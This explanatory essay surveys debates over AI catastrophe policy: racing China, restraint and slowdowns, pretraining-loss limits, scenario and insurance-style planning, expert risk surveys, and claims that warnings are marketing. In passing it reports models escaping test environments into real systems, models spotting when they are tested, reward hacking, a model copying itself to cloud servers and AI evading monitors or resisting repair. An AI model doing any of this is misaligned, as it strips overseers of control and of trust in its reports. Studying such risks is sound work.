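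The two main advocates also disagree about what China lacks. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that chips would not stop it for long. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Nvidia's then-current chips delivered only two to three times more performance for the money. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking machines the greatest bottleneck. If he is right, export controls alone can preserve an American lead for some years. Aschenbrenner's view implies that the controls help, but that the outcome depends more on power stations and on keeping secrets.

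### Whether the argument starts the race

A false story about a race can become true if enough people act on it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Once officials treat a technology as a matter of national survival, they favor military force and deterrence over cooperation against a shared danger. The reply borrows this idea from the scholar Nathan Sears, who used it to explain why states failed to eliminate serious threats to humanity in the twentieth century.

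For this to happen with AI, Chinese officials have to hear American talk of a race, believe it and change their own plans. A little evidence supports the early steps. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single anecdote about the mood of a debate, not a decision to build AGI, but it is what one would expect to see first.

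Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to recognise what is at stake whether or not anyone writes about it, because they will see trillion-dollar data centres, companies worth ten trillion dollars and AI systems doing the work of programmers. If he is right, keeping quiet would achieve little. But he also wants America to build those data centres, so the policy he recommends could itself alarm China.

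Aschenbrenner's third premise creates a worse difficulty, because it gives the country that is behind a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres. If a lead of a few months could let one country disarm another's nuclear forces, the country that is behind would need to attack before the lead became permanent. That reason would be stronger the more firmly Beijing believed the American argument. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win, but China would be running out of time to strike at about the same point.

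## The case for slowing down or restricting AI

The argument for restraint often starts from the same forecast as the argument for racing. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence soon, admits that nobody yet knows how to control it, and concludes that the United States needs a lead. People who favour restraint, including several who work for the companies building superintelligence, conclude that nobody should build it, or at least not quickly, until someone knows how to control it.

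### Acting before there is proof

People usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer fixes the rest of the fleet. This doesn't work for a failure that kills everyone, or for an AI that takes control and then resists repair.

Governments that wait for proof may act too late, because the clearest proof that an AI could overpower its makers would be that it had done so. Weaker signs may come first, but governments need time to respond. If progress becomes as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a law that takes six months to pass will apply to systems far more capable than the ones that prompted it.

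Slowing AI development helps only if people use the extra time. Researchers could work on alignment, companies could protect their model weights, and governments could train inspectors. This is probably the weakest part of the argument. If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, a slower pace achieves little, and some of that research has to be done on the more capable models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects AI to help a good deal with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to match how much it could speed up the training of new models. That is a guess, though Pachocki has access to the models and a job building them.

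### Losing control and misuse

The argument differs between capability scenarios and misuse scenarios. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* gives an example of a misuse scenario. Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, progressively more harmful. The same research could also help with vaccines. In a bioweapon scenario from the think tank RAND, people still have to make the pathogen, carry it somewhere and release it.

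Misuse can therefore be limited at several points without making AI less capable. AI companies can check who their customers are and refuse some requests, and laboratories that sell DNA can screen their orders. Governments can impose even narrower restrictions, such as keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, without slowing AI research. The RAND researchers thought safeguards in the command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if AI models were added to the chain of decisions.

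None of this does much about an AI that acts on its own, which may become dangerous inside the company developing it, before it has any customers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Sam Altman has since said that the industry's older safety frameworks focused on releasing finished models. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he says OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable, before large runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Most remedies for loss of control similarly apply during development, limiting what a company may train and how far it may use one model to build the next.

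A slower pace can also reduce misuse, because it gives defenders time to fix their software. But a halt to training does nothing about a dangerous model that anyone can already download. A campaigner who cites bioterrorism as a reason for a worldwide halt still has to show why screening customers and DNA orders would not be enough.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most uncompromising case for stopping in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence built with methods and knowledge like today's would kill everyone, whoever built it and however good their intentions.

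Their argument begins with how AI is trained. Instead of writing goals into a model, developers adjust billions of numbers until its output scores well. This can leave the model with aims that served it in training but differ from what its developers wanted. Their analogy is evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, but people later invented sweeteners that provide none. They argue that a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would have its own uses for the matter and energy people need, and could take them. Its developers would get only one attempt, because anything they learned from losing a war with it would come too late.

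Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor all large collections of AI chips. They suggest a cautious threshold of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. If nothing else worked, they would have governments destroy a data centre that defied the treaty. If they are right, neither an American victory in the AI race nor a delay of a few months would help.

The book includes an extinction story but doesn't present it as a forecast. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can be sure of losing without knowing the moves. People who fear superintelligence often struggle to describe how it would win. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over such fears, has written that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The chess comparison is a fair but limited reply, because it assumes an opponent that is playing to win, which is the point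 in dispute.

The weakest part of the case is its certainty. A model's aims may differ from its makers' without differing enough to kill anyone, and better training might narrow the gap. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives scores from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest of the four listed. However, the models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the lower scores less reassuring.

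### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Most people calling for restraint in 2026 asked for less than Yudkowsky and Soares. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July, staff at the leading companies asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing down. Coxon, who was 27, resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

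Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the probability at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years, or by about September 2036. Coxon's date was about six years earlier. The estimate covers only extinction and gives a lower bound but no upper bound. It doesn't include a figure for the chance if companies slowed down. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to".

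Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger, in a later post, called the risk from present models low. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Hubinger's estimate therefore supports controlling how companies use AI to develop AI, but gives little reason to withdraw today's chatbots.

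The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports Coxon's own requests. He thinks agreements between American companies to pace their work have become more feasible, but that preventing a global race may require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He says Anthropic's staff understand the danger and carry on because they expect a less careful company to get there first, which is the race argument about China applied to a rival company.

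Amodei wants to stay ahead of China, but he now also asks for restraint. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he also wants regulators to be able to block training inside a company, as well as commercial release. He estimates that leading American companies are a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If so, a company that delayed by six weeks would lose much of its lead over its American rivals while the country kept most of its lead over China, which is why he wants a law that binds all the American companies.

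### *AI 2040*, a recommended future

In the happy ending of *AI 2027*, the characters have only a few months to fix their AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, published in July 2026, gives its characters ten years. According to the group's announcement of the plan, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this story if the American and Chinese governments had not acted to delay it to 2040.

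The main proposed mechanism is a "verified slowdown", which the United States and China would agree to and other major powers would join. Development would continue, but over a decade or so instead of a single year, and several companies in several countries would do it in the open. Axios' *First look* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. Inspectors could then see what a company is training and how, while keeping the weights secret would stop thieves from copying a finished model.

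A slowdown may be more stable than a complete halt, provided that inspectors can find most of the chips. During a slowdown, a secret project would have to overtake legal projects that are still advancing, and do so with fewer chips, whereas during a halt it would only have to start work to get ahead. This partly answers Aschenbrenner, who rejected a treaty because a few months of secret work could bring dominance.

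*AI 2040* describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction, so it may have recommended the right thing even if no government signs a deal. *AI 2027*, by contrast, will have a detail wrong if China steals no model weights in 2027. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* defends the exercise on the grounds that people who cannot even picture a good outcome already have a problem.

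The presidents' decisions in *AI 2040* are recommendations, but the scenario also rests on predictions about things its writers can't choose, such as whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre and whether ten years is long enough to solve alignment. The story ends well partly because the same people wrote the plan and its results, so the ending is not evidence that the plan works. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, seems right to treat the scenario as a stress test of the claim that, if superintelligence is near, governing it takes a treaty on computing power instead of voluntary promises.

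In the story, American leaders have come by 2028 to see AI much as safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence that ties AI policy to relations with China. One commenter on the announcement doubts that politicians think this way and asks why a government so alarmed would leave the companies in private hands when it has legal powers to take them over.

### Limits that somebody can measure

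On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say the limits should change over time, and a company should pass each one only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. To pass the first limit, a company would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but they also call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

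They want to base the limits on perplexity and other evaluations. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Training scores it by its average loss:

L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

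Pachocki's post, published about a week before the proposal, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. At a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and stay within it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

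Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days after the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家 lists the figures he uses for OpenAI's models, along with the models' scores on an index that combines many capability tests.

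| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure and would respond to a limit on pretraining alone by using more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want, so the limit could make misalignment worse.

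Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and that companies' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI calculates its own on internal code that nobody else has. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that even on the same text, models get different scores if they split it into different tokens. A longer token is harder to guess, so a model can have a higher loss without being any worse.

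A limit based on measurement needs a quantity that rises with the danger and that rival companies calculate the same way. Somebody has to set the threshold before any company reaches it, outsiders have to be able to check the result, and everyone has to know what would allow a company to go further. For example, companies might agree to stop at a loss of 0.70 until their monitors catch 99% of the acts of sabotage that testers plant. Altman and Brockman name a quantity and a subject for the first test, but they don't give a threshold or say who would enforce it.

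Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, figures on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors who work inside the companies. He would also make companies wait before they use a new model to build its successor. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but harder to turn into a rule, because somebody has to decide what happens when the measures disagree.

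Outside checks are possible but incomplete. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Pauses are no easier to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run that the company says it delayed. The blogger still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

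Measurement can't fully replace scenarios. A loss of 0.70 shows how well a model predicts text, but someone still needs a threat model to explain why 0.70 is dangerous and 0.75 is not. A measured limit does offer a trigger that companies agreed on beforehand. In *AI 2027*, the committee has no such trigger and votes on whether to continue, with China close behind.

### Probabilities without a record

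Responding to Hubinger's estimate, Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people hear "10%" from a senior scientist as an expert finding, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right that the estimate lacks this basis. An insurer who gives a house a 10 percent chance of flooding has seen many houses flood. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", but his opinion adds no data.

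People who favour restraint can reply that a lack of data doesn't make the chance of extinction small. An estimate under 0.1 percent has no record of extinctions behind it either, and Hubinger did call the estimate personal. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by basing their case on how training works rather than on a percentage.

Even if the 10 percent estimate were reliable, a government would also need to know how much a particular slowdown would reduce the risk. The case for a ten-year delay would be very strong if it cut the risk from 10 percent to 2, but much weaker if it cut the risk only to 9.9 because nobody made progress on alignment or a secret project carried on. Hubinger did not compare the risk with and without a delay.

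### The price of waiting

Delaying advanced AI would also lead to deaths if the technology would cure diseases. ChinaTalk's podcast episode *ModelTalk* raises the question of how many cancer cures an 18-month pause would hold up. Nobody knows, but the more lives AI would save, the more a delay has to reduce the risk of extinction to break even. Suppose superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year. A ten-year delay would then lose 100 million lives, and with about 8 billion people alive, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1.25 percentage points to break even. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the delay would have to lower the chance by 7.5 points. If the risk of extinction were 10 percent, that would mean eliminating three-quarters of it, which is a lot to expect of any policy.

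Advocates of delay reply that cures can still arrive later, while extinction is permanent. They also point out that most proposals leave present AI in use. Altman says that "pacing" does not mean stopping and is worth the drawbacks. *AI 2040* goes further and predicts that people will become very rich during the delay. A footnote in the plan, which the commenter quotes beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, projects that the world economy will grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with limits on AI and robots. That is roughly 70 percent a year, against about 3 percent today. If the projection is right, people would lose little that they would notice, but this reply depends on a forecast at least as bold as anything in *AI 2027*.

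### Power for the enforcer

Enforcing a limit on AI requires knowing what everyone else is doing with their computers. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave this as a reason not to try to stop superintelligence. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. An authority strong enough to stop every project could also let a favoured one continue.

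The usual reply is that a race also concentrates power, because the winner gets the superintelligence. Altman now describes concentrated power and loss of human control as two dangers with a "narrow middle path" between them. *AI 2040* proposes such a path, with development spread across companies and countries that must work in the open, so that no single enforcer owns the only advanced AI. Inspectors would also need to watch far fewer people than "global surveillance" suggests, at least at first, because the most advanced chips are made in a handful of factories and used in very large data centers.

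Limits on chips may become less effective as training methods improve, because developers need fewer chips to reach the same ability. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold California's SB-53 uses to define a frontier model. A treaty that counted chips or operations would have to keep lowering its thresholds until it covered much smaller machines, or else restrict research into better methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Enforcing a delay until 2040 would therefore probably become more intrusive over time.

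## The case for using scenarios only to test plans

Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky want opposite policies, but each describes a catastrophe and then argues for the policy that would prevent it. Supporters of the planning view use scenarios only to find out where a plan would fail. They favour policies that would work in several different futures, including some they think unlikely.

The main reason, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk), is that neither knowledge of AI nor skill at forecasting produces reliable predictions about it, so researchers should also compare strategies across several plausible futures. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) explains that planners who rely on one scenario are more likely to anchor on it, letting their first guess about a risk distort all their later ones.

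### Official worst cases

Governments already plan this way for other dangers. British officials prepare for a "reasonable worst case", roughly the worst flood or pandemic they can envisage after excluding highly unlikely ones. A hospital can then work out how many beds it would need in that case, even though nobody has predicted that it will need them.

Somebody has to decide what to leave out, though. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the resulting plans did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out new risks that are more than two years ahead, or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. An official who expected superintelligence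 in 2030 would have to leave it out of the 2026 assessment, however dangerous it might be.

The United States has a more detailed exercise for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the federal government shares the cost of attacks with insurers, and every year the Treasury asks them to assess a hypothetical attack. In one from 2024, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The Treasury specified the street corner, the hour and the wind direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical bills. It announced a new scenario for 2026 in the Federal Register (2026), and the larger insurers have to respond.

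The Treasury does not ask how likely the attack is. An insurer can use the scenario to discover that it has covered too many buildings in one district, even if it does not believe that anyone will bomb them.

### Putting a price on a story

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar exercise for AI, with an estimate of frequency added. Regulators of medicines usually know what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and need to find out how often it happens. With AI, many of the possible disasters have never happened, and nobody has even imagined some of them. Writing a story about such a disaster gives people something specific to assess. The procedure has six steps:

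1. An agency, which could be a government body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real disasters and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the figures for real and imagined disasters into one estimate of the risk.
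5. The agency publishes the story and the new figures.
6. The agency writes another story, and the process repeats.

Decision-makers receive the combined estimate and can stop paying for new stories when another round would cost more than it is worth.

In one of the paper's own stories, a terrorist asks an AI system for help with a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. The story has separate steps, so a reader can see where someone might have intervened. For instance, the AI company could have reported the request, and the police could then have checked laboratories or warned subway officials.

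For the arithmetic, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. "Poisson" means that catastrophes arrive at random but at a constant average rate, so one disaster does not make the next more likely. "Compound" means that the size of each loss is random too. If λ (lambda) is the average number of catastrophes per year, ξ (xi) is the average loss from each, and the two are independent, the expected total loss is:

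E[X(t)] = λ × ξ × t

Suppose two teams of underwriters read the same story about an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. They agree that such an attack would cost $50 billion but disagree about how often to expect one.

| | Once in 50 years | Once in 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes per year (λ) | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 18% | 0.2% |

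If a safeguard costs $200 million a year and would stop every such attack, it is a bargain according to the first team and a waste of money according to the second. The story itself gives no way to tell which team is right. The model also assumes a decision-maker who cares only about average losses. But a government would lose nothing in most years and then $50 billion at once, and it might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid that, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

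Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much risk analysts miss if they rely mainly on past events. If such an analyst notices only a share π of the imagined risk, the estimate is off by (π − 1) × λ × ξ. With π at 0.1 and the first team's figures, the analyst leaves out $900 million a year. But this formula measures the error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the attack really comes once in 5,000 years, the analyst's $100 million is much closer to the truth than the underwriters' $1 billion. Adding stories raises the estimate, but whether that makes it more accurate depends on the underwriters' judgment.

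### Why the writers don't set the odds

People who have spent months writing a catastrophe scenario may come to find it plausible. A separate group can read the same scenario sceptically and estimate that it would almost never happen. For *AI 2027*, the same team wrote the plot and forecast the timelines.

The separation helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues consider a case where anxious underwriters push the combined estimate past the point where a regulator would ban or delay AI. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance a bad one. They also reject the idea that a scenario in which the world ends should automatically lead to the strictest regulation, and want any exercise that includes such a scenario to consider how people would respond.

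Terrorists could also learn from published stories, and a misaligned AI could use them to choose actions its overseers had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories private, but then fewer outsiders could check whether the writers and underwriters were doing a good job.

### Testing a plan against a story

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes a test that doesn't need underwriters. Anyone who recommends an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what would happen next. For example, someone who wants to beat China to AGI would have to say what the United States would do with a year's lead. Someone who wants to retrain displaced workers would have to name jobs that AI won't soon take as well.

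The group found a gap in its own plan this way. While drafting its next scenario, it had the United States and China agree to pause before either built a superhuman programmer, then realised that much of the technology for verifying such a deal did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its real policy priorities too. This is probably the best example of how scenarios can improve plans, because the gap is real even if nothing else in the story comes true.

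Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a determined author can write a story in which almost any policy succeeds. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should insist on but which is no reason to hire the builder. It also admits that writing a scenario can make its author overconfident and too attached to one future. A commenter objects to the test's rule that everyone in the story should follow their own incentives, because some national leaders act on ego or whim.

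### Testing a plan against several futures

A set of contrasting scenarios makes it harder to fixate on one. The UK Government Office for Science published such a set in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In "Slow Burn", the mildest of its five futures, AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The scenarios assume no policy response from the UK government, so that officials can add their own policy and see what would change.

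*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI quickly automates AI research and whether one developer dominates. To build them, the think tank listed 25 factors, cut them to nine and treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. It discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the results with the help of 20 outside experts. Like the British officials, it did not say how likely any scenario was.

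Suppose a government is deciding whether to encourage companies to publish their model weights. In the ending called "A bright winter", open models keep prices low and spread the benefits. In "Decentralised mayhem", hackers strip the safeguards from an open model and overwhelm small companies and local governments with ransomware. In "Silicon blackmail", a few companies become too powerful for governments to challenge, so open competitors would be welcome. Neither encouraging nor banning open models works in all three endings, but better cyber-defence would help in the second and do little harm in the others.

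A set of scenarios reflects its writers' choices even when it gives no likelihoods. The Centre's team deliberately left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think these futures unlikely. If a government counted how often open models cause trouble in these scenarios, the result would partly reflect the team's choices. The Centre has elsewhere recommended pairing scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections, which would make such choices easier to see.

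### Preparing for the response

Mengesha and colleagues plan around what a government would need to do in a crisis instead of how likely the crisis is. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can work out today who would notice, which agency would be in charge and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down, even if they don't know when or whether this will happen.

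The method covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. It uses scenarios that differ as much as possible, for example in whether somebody intended the harm. It then rates each government capability against each scenario by whether it would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether there is a substitute, how effective it would be, and what harm it might do to others.

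In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules it tried. Officials could improvise only one of the 13 in time for most crises, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. The team assigned the ratings itself and considers the ranking tentative. But the pilot shows fairly well that a government could name a lead agency for each kind of crisis before settling any argument about probabilities.

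Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology rather than a coming superintelligence, also favour resilience over prediction. They want to strengthen defences that limit many kinds of damage, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure. Their advice is good for cyberattacks and other disasters from which people can recover. It would do little against a superintelligence that had already taken control, so the advice depends on their forecast that this is unlikely.

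### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

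A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The financial threshold is fairly low compared with the others, at about a thousandth of the world's annual output. The experts estimated each risk twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and then assuming that they took "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

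| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10 percent or more. Even with precautions, they put all 24 at 5 percent or more. These figures do not support Hubinger's estimate, because they include events such as a $100 billion cyberattack, while the estimate covered only extinction.

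Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the figures up. The categories overlap, so an AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent likely. If one disaster would count under all 18, the chance of at least one might be little more than the 22 percent for the largest risk. The researchers did not ask for the combined chance, and no one can calculate it from the separate answers.

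The figures also look more precise than they are. The full estimate for dangerous capabilities is 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. That interval shows roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong such experts might be. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. In earlier studies, specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did.

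The fall from 22 to 12 percent is the kind of comparison Hubinger's estimate lacked, but it doesn't measure the effect of any particular law. The researchers described the precautions only briefly, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

### Frequencies without a history

Underwriters would face the same difficulty as these experts. They normally estimate a frequency by dividing the number of past events by the number of years. For a disaster that has never happened, that gives zero, which is too low if the disaster is possible. They also could not use a short history to choose between the two teams in the power-grid example. Four years without an attack, about the time since ChatGPT's release, would be 92 percent likely if attacks came once in 50 years and 99.9 percent likely if they came once in 5,000.

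Detail makes a scenario's frequency harder to estimate. An insurer needs to know the street corner to estimate the damage from the Atlanta bomb, but the frequency of a bomb at that corner at that hour is practically zero. The underwriters have to estimate the frequency of broadly similar attacks instead, and somebody must decide which attacks are similar enough to count. Carpenter and colleagues don't say how much of the scenario an attack must share, though the answer could easily change the estimated frequency by a factor of 100.

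Planners can avoid the problem by leaving out frequencies, as the Treasury and Mengesha's team do. They can still find out that no agency has the power to shut down a rented data centre. But they cannot say whether fixing this is worth $10 million or $1 billion, or whether the money would do more good in hospitals.

### Choices that don't suit every future

Better cyber-defence and a clear chain of command are useful in almost any future, but whether a government should allow the next large training run depends on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Allowing it could be fatal if they are right, and forbidding it could lead to many deaths if they are wrong. To choose, the government has to decide how much weight to give each possibility, which the planning view was supposed to make unnecessary.

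A government that uses scenarios only to test plans may end up favouring whatever is already happening, because companies keep training models while officials run exercises and postpone the decision.

The best reply is that planners can prepare for a choice before anyone has to make it. A government could pay for technology to verify a treaty, and pass a law that lets it stop a training run, without signing the treaty or stopping anything. These preparations would help a lot if the evidence changed suddenly. But Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't specify when to act, and the government would still need some estimate of the danger to decide whether to stop a training run.

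## The case that warnings of catastrophe serve the industry

Many of the best-known estimates of AI's danger come from people who build it or used to. Critics who see these warnings as hype say this is a reason to distrust them, because a company that calls its product a threat to humanity is also calling it the most powerful product in history.

Critics tend to make five claims together: that warnings advertise AI, attract money and recruits, produce rules that hurt smaller companies, turn insiders into the authorities on policy, and draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Each claim could be true without the others. Talk of extinction might help a company raise money, for instance, without making anyone care less about deepfakes. All five could also be true of a correct warning.

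### Fear as advertising

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a moderate version of the advertising claim in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, because buyers who hear that a system could end civilisation will assume that it can also do routine tasks such as answering emails. Richard Seymour is less charitable in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

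A column in The Straits Times, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, gives two examples. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it was supposedly too dangerous. The company eventually released it, and the main result was more curiosity about OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic let only a few vetted companies use its Mythos model, which it said could find flaws in a wide range of software.

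The two cases differ because Mythos did find previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. Anthropic's warning worked as an advertisement partly because it was accurate. A bank has good reason to pay for a tool that finds flaws in its software before criminals do.

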